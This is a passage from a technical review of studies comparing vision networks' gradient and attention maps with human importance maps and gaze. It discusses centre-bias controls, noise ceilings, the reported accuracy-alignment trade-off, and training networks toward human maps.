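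By Dice score, the human maps agreed better with each other than with Grad-CAM, averaging 0.45 between two human tasks and 0.27 between a human task and Grad-CAM. By correlation, however, drawings agreed better with Grad-CAM (0.54) than with the spontaneous gaze of the same people (0.39). One possible reason is that drawings and Grad-CAM maps are both broad. The combined drawings covered 74% of the average indoor scene, while combined spontaneous gaze covered only 19%. Müller and colleagues doubt that breadth is the whole explanation, because drawings and gaze differed more in area on indoor scenes and landscapes than on objects, yet their correlations were higher there.

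The experiment used one network, one attribution method and two categories per type, and results could differ between categories of the same type. Dining rooms gave results like those for objects because people focused on the table, while results for offices were closer to those for landscapes. The order of the tasks was also fixed, so participants already knew the pictures when they drew. Drawing agreed best with Grad-CAM, but this alone is no reason to prefer it. As Müller and colleagues point out, choosing the human task by its similarity to the network would be circular in a study meant to test that similarity.

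### Two different questions about importance

ClickMe measures which parts of an image are enough for recognition when everything else is blank, while a gradient map shows the effect of a very small change when the whole image is visible. So a network and a person could use exactly the same evidence and still produce different maps.

Suppose a dog's head and body each provide enough evidence for "dog". With $h$ for the visible evidence from the head and $b$ for that from the body, let the score be

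$$S = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - h - b)$$

This is the saturating function from the discussion of integrated gradients, now with two inputs, the head and the body. On a blank canvas, both inputs and the score are 0. Revealing the head raises the score to 1, the round ends, and the player's map shows only the head. In the full picture, both inputs are 1 and the score has levelled off, so its derivative with respect to each input is 0. Covering the head wouldn't change the score either.

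A part can also have a large gradient and be useless by itself. Suppose the score is $h(1 + c)$, where $h$ is the evidence from the head and $c$ is the evidence from a collar, with $h = 1$ and $c = 0.1$ in the full picture. The derivative is 1.1 with respect to $h$ and 1 with respect to $c$, so the gradient map shows the head and collar as almost equally important. On a blank canvas, the head alone scores 1 and the collar alone scores 0, so a sensible player would leave the collar out.

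Das and colleagues point out that if a region is sufficient for an answer, any larger region that contains it is sufficient too, so sufficiency does not determine a single map. The smallest sufficient region would be more informative, but it is hard to define in pixels, because people can still recognise a cat after someone blacks out random pixels all over it. In practice, the rules of the task determine how much people mark, and time limits, points and low pay per picture all push them to mark little.

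A test closer to ClickMe would reveal parts of the picture to the network on a blank canvas and record its score, much as the insertion test does. But a blank canvas is an unfamiliar image for the network and may mislead it in ways that would not mislead a person. Running the gradient test on people is hardly possible, since they would not notice a change of one brightness level in one pixel. A low correlation between a gradient map and a ClickMe map is therefore weak evidence that the network uses different parts of the object. Comparing several networks is safer, because the mismatch affects all of them, though not necessarily to the same degree. For example, a very confident network's score may have levelled off on more pictures than a less confident network's.

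### How resolution and blur change the score

Most of the large comparisons use rank correlation. Fel and colleagues averaged the ClickMe maps for each picture and correlated the result with the network's plain gradient map. They chose the plain gradient because it works for every network and has no settings to adjust. Das and colleagues shrank both maps to a 14 by 14 grid before correlating them.

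The choice of resolution can matter more than it seems. Take a human map of six pixels, (1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6), and a network map, (0, 4, 1, 6, 3, 8). The network's ranks are (1, 4, 2, 5, 3, 6), the squared differences add up to 10, and

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \cdot 10}{6 \cdot 35} = 0.71$$

Averaging neighbouring pairs in both maps gives (1.5, 3.5, 5.5) for the person and (2, 3.5, 5.5) for the network, which raises the rank correlation to 1. The network and the human data are unchanged. The averaging removed only the zigzag in the network's map, the kind of pattern that max pooling and strides can produce.

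Averaging can also hide a real disagreement. If a person's map is (1, 0, 1, 0) and the network's is (0, 1, 0, 1), the correlation is −1. Averaging adjacent pairs turns both maps into (0.5, 0.5), and the disagreement disappears. A blur as wide as a lens could have a similar effect on the picture of glasses, where people marked the frame and not the lenses.

Christian, Haputhanthri and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models*, measured how blurring affects real maps. Working at Princeton University, they compared people's gaze with maps from four networks that write captions for photographs. They blurred each network's maps by eleven different amounts and chose the best amount using pictures excluded from the final score. Blurring raised every network's agreement with human gaze, by between 3.5 and 14.4 percentage points of the human ceiling. The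 order of the four networks stayed the same, but some gaps nearly closed, and in one task the gap between the top two fell from 6.5 points to 1.1. Blurring may therefore change the size of a network's lead without changing the ranking. Gradient maps are much more speckled, so they could be even more sensitive to blurring.

### The human ceiling

Since people disagree with each other, researchers usually divide a network's correlation with human maps by the agreement between people. In the comparison by Fel and colleagues, the best network was "38% aligned" with people, which means its correlation was 38% of the agreement between people, not that it matched them on 38% of pictures or pixels. The agreement between people was 0.66, so the network's raw rank correlation was about 0.38 × 0.66, or 0.25.

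Ceilings from different studies do not measure the same thing:

| Human maps | What researchers correlated | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Clicktionary, three experiments | Averages of two random halves of the players | 0.88, 0.79 and 0.85 |
| ClickMe | Averages of two random halves of the players | 0.66 |
| Deblurring | Maps of single people | 0.62 |
| Gaze while describing pictures, two tasks | Maps of single people | 0.27 and 0.25 |

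Averaging maps from more people cancels out more of their individual quirks, so split-half agreement rises with the number of people. The first Clicktionary experiment had 46 participants, while a ClickMe picture has 2.4 maps on average, so ClickMe's lower ceiling does not necessarily mean that its players agreed less about what matters.

It is also doubtful whether 0.66 is the right number to divide by. It is the agreement between two half-size groups, but the network faces the average of the whole group, which is less noisy than either half. If every person's map is a shared pattern plus independent noise, and $r$ is the split-half correlation, then textbook formulas give

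$$R = \frac{2r}{1 + r}, \qquad \rho_{\max} = \sqrt{R}$$

Here $R$ is the expected agreement between the whole group and a new group of the same size, and $\rho_{\max}$ is the correlation between the whole group's average and the noise-free shared pattern. The standard correction for unreliability divides by $\rho_{\max}$. Fel and colleagues do not make this correction. The last two rows of the next table were calculated for this report from their figure of 0.66.

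| Yardstick | Value | A raw correlation of 0.25 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement of two half-size groups | 0.66 | 38% |
| Expected agreement of two full-size groups | 0.80 | 32% |
| Agreement of the full group with the noise-free pattern | 0.89 | 28% |

A network that reproduced the shared pattern perfectly would score 0.89, or 135% of the reported ceiling of 0.66. "Ceiling" is therefore a slightly misleading name, since a network could exceed it. The formulas assume ordinary correlations and independent noise, so the corrected values are only approximate for rank correlations averaged over many pictures.

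Either correction lowers every network's percentage by the same factor, so the ranking of networks on one dataset doesn't change. The correction matters for claims about how far networks are from people, and for comparisons between datasets with different numbers of players. It deals only with noise in the human maps, so speckle in the gradient map still lowers the score.

The difference is larger when networks are compared with the agreement between single people. Christian and colleagues correlated each network's map with the gaze of one participant at a time and divided by the average agreement between two participants, which was 0.27 in one of their tasks. By the same reasoning, a noise-free map of the shared pattern would have a correlation of √0.27, or 0.52, with a single participant, about twice that average. A network at 89% of the two-participant "upper bound" predicts one person's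 gaze almost as well as another person's gaze does, but it may still be far from the best possible prediction.

### Correcting for the middle of the picture

Photographers tend to put their subject in the middle, and people tend to look there anyway. In the data from Das and colleagues, a single artificial map, brightest at the centre and identical for every picture and question, had an average rank correlation of 0.46 with the human maps. The attention maps of the question-answering networks, which show how strongly a network weights each region when computing its answer, reached only 0.25 to 0.26. A model of where people look during free viewing reached 0.50, but it also had a correlation of 0.88 with the centre map.

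Das and colleagues then dropped every human map that correlated positively with the centre map. On the remaining pictures, the free-viewing model's score fell to −0.06 and the best network's to 0.11, so the network was now ahead. This control is harsh because it keeps only pictures whose important region lies away from the middle, where any map with a centre bias is bound to do badly. The result may not hold for ordinary pictures.

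Fel and colleagues used a simpler control. They scored the average of the ClickMe maps, which is the same for every picture, as though a network had produced it. Only 42 of the 84 networks they tested scored higher.

A third option is partial correlation, which keeps all the pictures and removes the part of the agreement that the centre can explain. If $n$ is the network map, $h$ the human map and $c$ the centre map, then

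$$\rho_{nh \cdot c} = \frac{\rho_{nh} - \rho_{nc}\,\rho_{hc}}{\sqrt{(1 - \rho_{nc}^2)(1 - \rho_{hc}^2)}}$$

Christian and colleagues applied this to their captioning networks and to GBVS, an algorithm for bottom-up saliency. In one task, the raw correlation with people's gaze was 0.24 for the best network and 0.21 for GBVS. The network's maps had a correlation of 0.55 with the centre map, while those of GBVS had 0.93. The centre map's correlation with gaze was 0.20. With these values, the formula gives about 0.16 for the network and 0.05 for GBVS, in line with the results in the paper, because nearly all of GBVS's correlation with gaze came from marking the middle of the image.

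Such a correction can remove too much. When a dog sits in the middle of the photograph and both the network and the person mark the dog, their agreement is real, but the formula still attributes some of it to the centre. The raw value probably overstates the agreement and the corrected one probably understates it, so a study should report both.

### High scores for nearly uniform maps

The captioning study also shows that a map can score well while hardly distinguishing one part of a picture from another. Christian and colleagues built four networks by combining two image encoders, a convolutional network and a vision transformer, with two text decoders. One decoder was an LSTM, which keeps a running summary of the caption, and the other was a Transformer, which uses all the words so far. At each word the decoder assigns attention weights to 196 patches of the picture, and the averages of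 these weights served as the network's maps. These maps are not based on gradients, but the scoring problem is the same for any kind of map.

49 people looked at 200 photographs while an eye tracker recorded their gaze. In the "social" task, 27 of them said what a person in the picture was paying attention to, and in the "describe" task the other 22 described the scene. The table gives agreement with gaze as a percentage of the agreement between two people, before and after the correction for the centre.

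| Map | Social, raw | Social, corrected | Describe, raw | Describe, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional encoder, LSTM | 89 | 68 | 89 | 54 |
| Vision transformer, LSTM | 81 | 66 | 83 | 63 |
| Convolutional encoder, Transformer | 74 | 54 | 61 | 48 |
| Vision transformer, Transformer | 57 | 52 | 48 | 36 |
| Average gaze map of the other pictures | 74 | −2 | 94 | −3 |
| Outline of every person in the picture | 98 | 92 | 80 | 72 |

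The maps from the two networks with LSTM decoders correlated best with the human maps, but they were almost flat. Christian and colleagues measured the spread of each map by its entropy $H$, scaled so that 1 means equal weight everywhere and 0 means all the weight on one patch. The effective number of patches is then $196^H$. It was about 18 and 26 for people in the two tasks and about 195 for the LSTM networks. The networks with Transformer decoders were closer to people on this measure, at 91 to 148 patches, although their maps correlated less with the human maps.

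Rank correlation can compare network weights with human gaze times because it uses only the order of the values. Weights of 0.0050, 0.0051 and 0.0052 on three patches have a perfect rank correlation with gaze times of 0, 1 and 100. Das and colleagues regarded ignoring the size of the differences as an advantage, since a simple setting can make a network's attention more or less peaked without changing the order of the regions. However, a network that relies on one region can get the same score as a network that barely prefers it.

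The use of ranks does not fully explain the LSTM networks' higher scores, because these networks also did better on five other measures, including one that adds up the overlap of the two maps and is sensitive to how concentrated they are. A flat map overlaps a little with any pattern of gaze, while a sharp peak in the wrong place overlaps with almost nothing. Christian and colleagues suggest that diffuse maps also benefit from the glances people make while they explore a new picture. The decoders differed in size and depth as well as in type, so the study does not show that the LSTM design itself caused the higher scores.

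Comparing maps between the two tasks is another way to test them, because people look at different things when their purpose changes. The correlation between people's average maps for the two tasks was 0.66. It was higher for the two LSTM networks (0.75 and 0.77), whose maps changed less than people's did, and lower for the two Transformer networks (0.34 and 0.35), whose maps changed more. The scores for single pictures did not show these differences.

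## Comparisons of many networks with human maps

The first comparisons of network maps with human maps used a single network, and the latest cover several hundred. In the largest comparisons, agreement with human maps rose with a network's accuracy up to a point and then fell. These comparisons used gradient maps, whose speckle and smoothness vary between architectures, so the fall could come from those differences rather than from changes in which parts of the image the networks use.

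### From one network to thousands of participants

In 2017, Linsley and colleagues compared Clicktionary maps with three kinds of map from VGG16. Only the layer-wise relevance propagation maps had a correlation distinguishable from zero.

| Compared with Clicktionary maps | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| VGG16, sensitivity analysis | 0.03 |
| VGG16, class activation mapping | 0.10 and 0.06 (two experiments) |
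| VGG16, layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.33 |

Class activation mapping requires a new final layer, and the researchers kept the version whose maps correlated best with the human ones. Despite this advantage, its correlations were close to zero. The best result, 0.33, was less than half the agreement between groups of players. But a study of one network cannot show whether better networks produce maps closer to human ones.

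*Comparing Object Recognition in Humans and Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (van Dyck, Kwitt and colleagues, 2021) reports a small study that compared three networks with 45 people. The people looked at 420 photographs from 12 categories while a camera tracked their eyes. The researchers divided each photograph into 16 blocks and checked whether people's average fixation in the first 150 milliseconds fell in the same block as the peak of a network's Grad-CAM map.

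Two of the networks, a standard ResNet18 and vNet, were trained only on about 15,000 photographs of the 12 categories. vNet's units cover larger areas of the image in each successive layer, as neurons do along the visual pathway. vNet matched people's block in 17.14% of the photographs and ResNet18 in 11.67%, compared with 6.25% by chance. The third network, a ResNet18 first trained on ImageNet, was the most accurate but agreed least with people's fixations. It categorised 95.48% of the photographs correctly, compared with 89.96% for people.

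The chance level of 6.25% is too low, however, because it assumes that a fixation is equally likely to fall in any block, and almost all the average fixations fell in the four central blocks. Picking one of these four at random would match people in nearly 25% of the photographs, more often than vNet did. The peaks of vNet's maps also tended to lie near the middle, while those of both ResNet18 versions were more often near the margins, so centre bias may partly explain vNet's lead.

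Van Dyck and colleagues also measured the average difference between the whole gaze map and the whole Grad-CAM map. It was 0.22 for vNet, 0.29 for the first ResNet18 and 0.32 for the most accurate network. They warn that resolution distorts this comparison, because the last layer has a four-by-four grid in vNet and a seven-by-seven grid in ResNet18, while gaze can fall anywhere.

Langlois, Zhao and colleagues (2021) obtained a more favourable result with a much larger human dataset. *Passive attention in artificial neural networks predicts human visual selectivity* reports 79 new experiments with 7,810 participants. It uses "passive attention" for maps that an attribution method makes from a trained network, and "active" for maps from attention modules built into the network. The passive maps overlapped significantly with human maps from six tasks. The appendix lists, among others, ratings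 of image patches by 225 people, a test of how well 1,575 people discriminated visual detail, and a spatial memory task with 2,250 people.

Langlois and colleagues then used the maps to mask pictures. In a speeded test, people classified pictures masked with network maps more easily than pictures with control masks. Masks made from human maps also affected how well the networks recognised the pictures. This is better evidence than a correlation, because it shows that the parts a network map picks out are useful to people. However, a map that simply marked out the object might have a similar effect, and networks can differ greatly from one another even when their maps overlap significantly with human maps.

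### Accuracy and agreement in 84 networks

Fel and colleagues were the first to compare enough networks to look for a trend. Their 84 networks included about 50 convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, others trained on additional data, ten vision transformers, six networks trained without labels, and 13 trained to withstand noise or adversarial changes. They compared each network's plain gradient maps with the ClickMe maps of ImageNet validation pictures and expressed the score as a percentage of the human ceiling.

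The maps of DenseNet121, a convolutional network in which each layer also receives the features of earlier layers, agreed most with human maps, at 38% of the ceiling. The most accurate network, a ConvNeXt that classified 85.8% of ImageNet pictures correctly, reached 22%. BagNet33, which adds up evidence from small patches of the picture, also reached 22%, with an accuracy of 63%. Fel and colleagues describe a trade-off in which networks more accurate than DenseNet121 have become less like people.

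The human maps also included less of the background than the networks' maps and concentrated on parts such as an animal's face or the blade of a shovel. Clicktionary maps gave a similar trade-off. The networks' scores on the two human datasets had a correlation of 0.77.

The charts' emphasis on the Pareto frontier weakens the paper's result. The frontier consists of the networks that no other network beats on both accuracy and agreement. Beyond the network with the highest agreement, agreement on the frontier can only fall as accuracy rises, even if the scores are random. Suppose three networks have accuracies of 70%, 75% and 80% and agreement scores of 20%, 38% and 30%. The last two form the frontier, where agreement falls, although the most accurate network agrees better with people than the least accurate one does. The evidence for a decline therefore has to come from how far and how consistently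 the scores fall. The drop from 38% to 22% is large, but it compares only two networks, picked from the ends.

The other weakness is that all the scores are low. Half of the networks predicted human maps no better than the centre-bias control, a fixed blob in the middle of the image. A difference of a few points between two such networks may have little to do with how they recognise objects.

Fel and colleagues suggest two reasons for the trade-off. Recent networks may have become better than people at labelling ImageNet images, or they may exploit shortcuts in the dataset, such as backgrounds that often appear with certain labels. They consider the two equally likely, partly because many ImageNet labels are wrong, so it is unclear what better-than-human accuracy would mean.

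### Several hundred networks and smoothed gradients

In a follow-up, *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) extended the comparison to a much larger collection of networks from the PyTorch Image Models library, which provides standard implementations of a decade of architectures and training methods. They measured accuracy on a version of ImageNet that accepts several correct labels per picture and has a human score based on five people. On this test, 111 networks (30%) were as accurate as people, and four were more accurate.

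This time the network maps were smoothed gradients. Agreement with ClickMe again rose with accuracy and then fell. An adversarially trained ResNet50 now agreed best, capturing about half of the variance in the human maps, and agreement dropped steeply among more accurate networks. The training data and training method helped to explain how well a network agreed with people up to the peak, but not beyond it. Linsley, Feng and Serre conclude that accurate networks increasingly rely on background textures, overall image statistics and even printed labels.

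The larger sample includes 111 networks with human-level accuracy, so the best agreement found among them is less likely to be low by chance than it would be with only a few networks. Smoothing also removes some of the speckle that could have lowered the scores of particular architectures in the earlier study.

However, the network at the peak was adversarially trained. Adversarial training both smooths gradients and lowers accuracy, so networks trained this way will tend to have middling accuracy but unusually high agreement with human maps. Most of the more accurate networks probably had ordinary training, so the steep drop in agreement past the peak may be due more to the change in training method than to the higher accuracy.

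Fel (2024), in *Sparks of Explainability*, supports the idea that smooth gradients matter by themselves. His thesis links closer agreement with human reasoning to 1-Lipschitz networks, whose output can change by no more than the input does:

$$|f(x) - f(x')| \le \|x - x'\|$$

The gradient of such a network can never be longer than 1. This restriction seems to bring the network's maps closer to human maps, even though it contains no information about which parts of a picture people use.

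Smoothness cannot be the only factor, because the 84 networks in the earlier study included some trained for robustness, yet the ordinary DenseNet121 produced the maps closest to the human ones.

### When the map changes with the network

The main alternative explanation is that gradient maps show less accurately what newer architectures use. This could explain the ConvNeXt result. In tests by Muzellec and colleagues, ConvNeXt's plain gradients had a faithfulness score of −0.01, compared with 0.18 for ResNet50V2. If a map doesn't show what ConvNeXt relies on, we can learn little about ConvNeXt from how the map differs from human maps.

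An architecture can affect the gradient map through the way it divides the picture into patches. ConvNeXt and vision transformers first divide the picture into non-overlapping patches and apply the same filters to each. In the backward pass, every patch therefore gets the same pattern of filter weights, scaled by the signal for that patch. For example, if four patches of two pixels have backward signals of 1, 2, 4 and 1, and the filter has weights (1, 3), the gradient map is (1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 12, 1, 3). If the human map gives both pixels in each patch an importance equal to that patch's signal, it is (1, 1, 2, 2, 4, 4, 1, 1).

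| Map | Patch 1 | Patch 2 | Patch 3 | Patch 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 1, 1 | 2, 2 | 4, 4 | 1, 1 |
| Gradient | 1, 3 | 2, 6 | 4, 12 | 1, 3 |

The network and the person agree completely about the patches, but the rank correlation across pixels is only 0.73. Averaging within each patch raises it to 1. The effect is probably smaller in a real network, because it has many filters whose patterns partly even out.

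Fel and colleagues repeated their comparison after shrinking the maps by factors of 4 and 16, and the trade-off remained. At a factor of 16, a map of 224 by 224 pixels has only 14 by 14 values, so fine speckle and patterns within small patches are very unlikely to fully explain the trade-off.

Shrinking the maps does not make them all equally trustworthy. After Muzellec and colleagues filtered out the high frequencies, ConvNeXt's faithfulness score was still far below ResNet50V2's. This comparison is rough because the scores also depend on how each network reacts to missing pixels. Saturation may also affect very confident networks more than others, and shrinking the maps cannot undo it.

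The kind of map used can change a network's score considerably. For a vision transformer, Fel and colleagues computed both gradient maps and attention rollouts, which combine the attention weights of all layers into one estimate of how much each patch contributes. The gradient maps reached 28.7% of the human ceiling, while the rollouts had a correlation of 0.393 with the human maps. If that is a raw correlation, it is about 60% of the ceiling. If Fel and colleagues had already divided it by the ceiling, it is 39%. Either figure exceeds DenseNet121's top score of 38%.

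Ranking the transformer first on this basis would be unfair, because convolutional networks have no attention weights from which to compute a rollout. A rollout is also the same for every class, so it may show where the object is rather than why the network chose the label. But the result means that a vision transformer's rank depends heavily on the kind of map. A stronger test would apply one gradient-free method, such as RISE, to all 84 networks, so that the smoothness of the maps came from the same random masks for every network.

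### A timed test with partly hidden pictures

Fel and colleagues also ran an experiment that did not use importance maps for the networks. They asked 199 people, recruited online, to decide as fast as possible whether a picture contained an animal. The 200 pictures came from Clicktionary and showed five kinds of animal, such as bald eagles and border collies, and five kinds of vehicle.

Each picture was greyscale and showed only part of the object, against a background of scrambled noise. A program chose the visible part by starting from the pixel that Clicktionary players had marked as most important and spreading outwards, favouring important pixels, until it had uncovered between 1% and 100% of the marked area. The visible part was always centred in the picture. According to the main text, people saw each picture for 400 milliseconds and had another 150 to respond, but the appendix gives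 a total limit of 650 milliseconds. Nobody saw the same picture twice.

The networks received the same pictures. A network's answer counted as "animal" if the most probable of its 1000 classes was an animal. For people and for each network, the researchers plotted relative accuracy, which is accuracy divided by accuracy on intact pictures, against the amount uncovered. An observer who gets 90% right on intact pictures and 72% at some stage would have a relative accuracy of 0.8 at that stage. This puts observers with different overall accuracy on the same scale, so the curves show how quickly each observer's accuracy rises as more of the picture is uncovered.

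Networks that were more accurate on ImageNet again tended to be less like people, and BagNet33 matched people best. An ordinary vision transformer needed more of the object than people did. This test uses no gradients, so speckle, patch patterns and saturated scores cannot explain the result. It is the best evidence that the trade-off between accuracy and similarity to people is not just a by-product of gradient maps.

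It does not show that the networks rely on different parts of the object. Some of them may perform worse on grey pictures and scrambled noise, which look nothing like their training images. The program also uncovered the parts in order of their importance to people, so the test cannot show which parts a network relies on most. Ten categories are also a narrow basis for a claim about object recognition in general.

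BagNet33's win is also a reason for caution, because the network largely ignores how its patches fit together. People depend heavily on shape, which is the most important cue for human object recognition according to work that van Dyck and colleagues cite. A network can evidently gain accuracy at a human-like rate in this test and still recognise objects very differently from people.

The tests also give only loosely similar rankings of which networks are most like people. BagNet33 came first in the timed test, but its gradient maps reached only 22% of the human ceiling. Across the ordinary networks, scores in the timed test correlated at 0.51 with agreement on ClickMe and at 0.21 with agreement on Clicktionary. Fel and colleagues could not distinguish the second correlation from zero, even though the Clicktionary maps had determined which parts of the pictures were visible in the timed test.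 A network's agreement with people about where the important parts are is therefore a poor guide to whether it uses them as people do.

Other behavioural evidence suggests the opposite. Linsley, Feng and Serre cite repeated findings that networks' decisions, including their patterns of mistakes, have become more like people's as accuracy improved. Fel and colleagues mention progress in recognising objects obscured by noise, but also other studies in which more accurate networks were worse at predicting human perception. Whether accurate networks "see less like people" depends on the task used to compare them.

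### Recordings from the visual cortex

Neural recordings provide another check that does not use gradient maps. Brain-Score, a public benchmark, compares networks with recordings from the primate inferotemporal cortex, a late stage of the visual pathway important for recognising objects. For each layer, a linear formula predicts the neurons' responses from the activity of the layer's units. The layer that predicts them best is then tested on recordings not used to fit the formula.

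Linsley, Feng and Serre report that these predictions improved with ImageNet accuracy up to about 70%, where the predictions explained roughly half of the variation in the neurons' responses. Among more accurate networks, the predictions got worse. The trend lines in their charts follow the best networks rather than all of them, so the earlier caution about frontiers also applies here.

The second set of recordings is closer to an importance map. Monkeys looked at different places in the same photograph while electrodes recorded from their inferotemporal cortex, which gave a map of how strongly the neurons responded to each part. The turning point here was TResNet, a version of ResNet designed to run fast on graphics processors. EVA-02, a 2023 network that outperformed people on the multi-label ImageNet test, predicted the neurons no better than MobileNetV3, a small network from 2019. The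 number of layers, the number of parameters, the training data and the choice between convolutions and a transformer did not explain which networks beyond the turning point did better.

The recordings rule out noisy gradients as the cause of this particular decline. But they cannot confirm that accurate networks rely on different parts of a photograph than people do, because a layer may predict neurons poorly for many other reasons, such as containing the same information in a form that a linear formula cannot easily extract. The method also reduces the units' activity to a smaller set of numbers before fitting the formula. A very large network could lose more in that step than a small one, so this measure may also depend on architecture.

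Gradient maps, the timed test and the recordings have different weaknesses, so measurement problems are unlikely to explain all three declines. Together, the declines support the claim that higher ImageNet accuracy no longer reliably makes a network a better model of biological vision. The stronger claim, that more accurate networks use parts of the image that differ more from those people use, still depends mainly on gradient maps. Much of the evidence comes from one group at Brown University, which created Clicktionary and ClickMe and ran both of the large comparisons. A test by other researchers with different human maps would be particularly useful.

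### Larger networks and object masks

Another way to check the trend is to vary a network's size and use several attribution methods. Cedro and Chlebus (2026), in *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, did this with 11 networks, five methods and three collections of images: pet photographs, chest X-rays of COVID-19 patients, and X-rays showing a collapsed lung. They compared each map with a mask of the animal or of the diseased area. If the mask $G$ covers $K$ pixels and $P_K$ is the set of the $K$ highest-ranked pixels in the map, their first measure is

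$$\mathrm{RRA} = \frac{|P_K \cap G|}{K}$$

A random ranking scores, on average, the fraction of the picture that the mask covers. For the pets this is 0.297.

| Network | Parameters (millions) | Plain gradient, pets | Grad-CAM, pets |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 11.2 | 0.337 | 0.368 |
| ResNet-101 | 42.5 | 0.345 | 0.411 |
| DenseNet-121 | 6.9 | 0.352 | 0.383 |
| DenseNet-201 | 18.1 | 0.356 | 0.368 |
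| ViT-B/16 | 85.5 | 0.343 | 0.313 |
| ViT-L/16 | 302.8 | 0.320 | 0.315 |

The plain gradients were only slightly better than random, whatever the size of the network. Cedro and Chlebus also used a second measure, which rewards positive values inside the mask and negative values outside it. They ran 90 tests of the effect of size, and 48 showed no significant difference. The largest network in its family scored best in 11 tests, and smaller ones matched or beat it in the other 31. Most of the differences were very small.

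Larger networks did not automatically give maps closer to what people mark, but these results do not confirm a decline in similarity either. The networks varied in size, but nearly all of them classified the pets almost perfectly, so the study cannot test how the maps change as accuracy rises. The largest differences in the study came from the attribution method and the dataset.

An object mask also differs from an importance map because it gives a dog's tail the same value as its face. Suppose a dog fills 30% of a picture, its face fills 6%, and a network relies only on the face. If the network's map ranks the face first and everything else at random, it scores about 0.40 against the mask. A map that ranked the whole dog first would score 1, but the map that ranked the face first would be closer to ClickMe, where players mostly marked faces.

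Small masks create the opposite problem. In the X-rays of collapsed lungs, the marked area covers just 1.4% of the image on average, and all the scores were between 0.01 and 0.04. Yet given one X-ray with a collapsed lung and one without, most of the networks ranked the one with the collapsed lung higher about 80% to 87% of the time. They may have used evidence outside the marked area, or the maps may have been too imprecise to match such a small area.

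## Training networks to match human maps

Comparing finished networks cannot show why some maps are closer to human ones, because the networks differ in architecture, training data and accuracy all at once. In a more direct experiment, researchers take one architecture, add a term to the training loss that pushes its map towards a human map, and check what else changes. If the network's decisions also become more human-like, the map probably reflects something about how it recognises objects. If only the map changes, the network may have learned to produce a human-like map while still recognising objects the same way as before.

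### Penalising gradients outside a marked region

Ross and colleagues (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, asked people only to mark the parts of the input that should not matter. Let $A_d$ be 1 for a pixel marked as irrelevant and 0 for any other. In the form given by *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (2022), the loss for one image is

$$L = L_{\text{class}} + \lambda \sum_d \left(A_d\, \frac{\partial}{\partial x_d}\sum_k \log p_k\right)^2$$

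Here $L_{\text{class}}$ is the usual classification loss, $p_k$ is the probability of class $k$, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Ross and colleagues advise choosing λ so that the two terms are similar in size. Under this penalty, the network can still use anything outside the marked region.

*Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* (Ross, 2018) states the premise that if an explanation faithfully describes a model's behaviour, forcing the explanation to fit expert knowledge should change the behaviour too. But a map that was faithful before training may stop being faithful once the network is trained to make it look right.

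### The neural harmonizer

The neural harmonizer, which Fel and colleagues introduced alongside their comparison of 84 networks, gives the network a target for the important parts of the map. It builds a stack of progressively smaller copies of the gradient map $g$ and the human map $h$, blurring each copy before shrinking it. At every size it standardises both maps, which means subtracting the map's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. It then sets negative values to zero, so only the areas of above-average importance count, and measures the distance between the two maps:

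$$L = L_{\text{class}} + \lambda_1 \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left\| z(P_i(g))^+ - z(P_i(h))^+ \right\| + \lambda_2 \sum_j \theta_j^2$$

$P_i$ is the copy at size $i$, $z$ is the standardisation, and the plus sign means keeping the positive part. The last term penalises large weights $\theta_j$. Standardising matters because gradients can be thousands of times smaller than click counts, and because the network could otherwise change the loss just by scaling its gradients up or down.

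An invented row of four pixels shows the effect of using several sizes, with plain averages of neighbouring pairs in place of the blur:

| | Full size | Standardised, positive part | Half size | Standardised, positive part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | (0, 0, 4, 4) | (0, 0, 1, 1) | (0, 4) | (0, 1) |
| Network | (0, 2, 0, 6) | (0, 0, 0, 1.63) | (1, 3) | (0, 1) |

At half size, the network's map and the person's map agree perfectly. At full size, the distance between them is 1.18, because the network's map is speckled and the person's is even. The harmonizer therefore trains the network to make its gradient smoother as well as better placed.

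Fel and colleagues trained four networks this way on the whole ImageNet training set, using ClickMe maps for the images that had them and only the classification loss for the rest. For a vision transformer (ViT), agreement with human maps of validation images rose from 28.7% to 72.6% of the human ceiling (a raw rank correlation of about 0.48), and accuracy rose by 4%. VGG16 and ResNet50 improved similarly, while EfficientNetB0's agreement rose a lot but its accuracy hardly rose. Agreement with the separately collected Clicktionary maps also improved.

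The accuracy gains need a control for the training recipe. Fel and colleagues confirmed that VGG16 and ResNet50 matched but did not exceed their published accuracy when trained with the same recipe but without the harmonizer. They mention no such check for the ViT, so part of its gain could come from the recipe.

The more interesting result comes from the timed test with partly revealed pictures, which the training did not target. The harmonized ViT's accuracy rose with the amount revealed much as people's did, while the ordinary ViT's did not. This is evidence of a change in behaviour, but it is not entirely independent of the training, because the test uncovered the parts that Clicktionary players had marked, and those maps correlate strongly with ClickMe. The test also shows that the network can use these parts when it sees little else, but not that it has stopped using the background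 when the background is visible. Fel goes further in his thesis, describing the training as being right for the right reasons.

### How a map can match without matching reasons

There are several ways for a network to produce the desired gradient without giving up a shortcut. Suppose a white square in the corner identifies cars, and let $s$ be its brightness, 1 when the square is there and 0 when it isn't. A network can turn this into evidence for "car" with two ReLU units:

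$$e(s) = 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(s - \tfrac14) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(s - \tfrac34)$$

The evidence is 1 with the square and 0 without it, so the network relies on the square completely. But the derivative is zero in both cases, because the function is flat at 0 and 1 and rises only between them. The penalty on gradients in the corner is therefore zero.

The score shift that Srinivas and Fleuret described gives a network another way to match human maps without changing its classifications. A unit that detects faces and feeds equally into all 1,000 class scores would make every score's gradient highlight faces, as ClickMe players did, without affecting which class scores highest. If the harmonizer differentiates the class score, it rewards such a unit. Ross and colleagues' penalty does not, because it starts from the probabilities, which stay the same when all the scores shift equally.

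Grad-CAM maps can also mislead, because a map may highlight only the dog when the network is also using the grass around it. Units in late layers respond to large areas of the image, so a feature located over the dog can carry information about the grass.

None of this shows that trained networks take these routes. The harmonized ViT's behaviour on partly revealed pictures suggests that it did more than add a useless face detector. But the training loss does not distinguish the two cases, so other evidence is needed.

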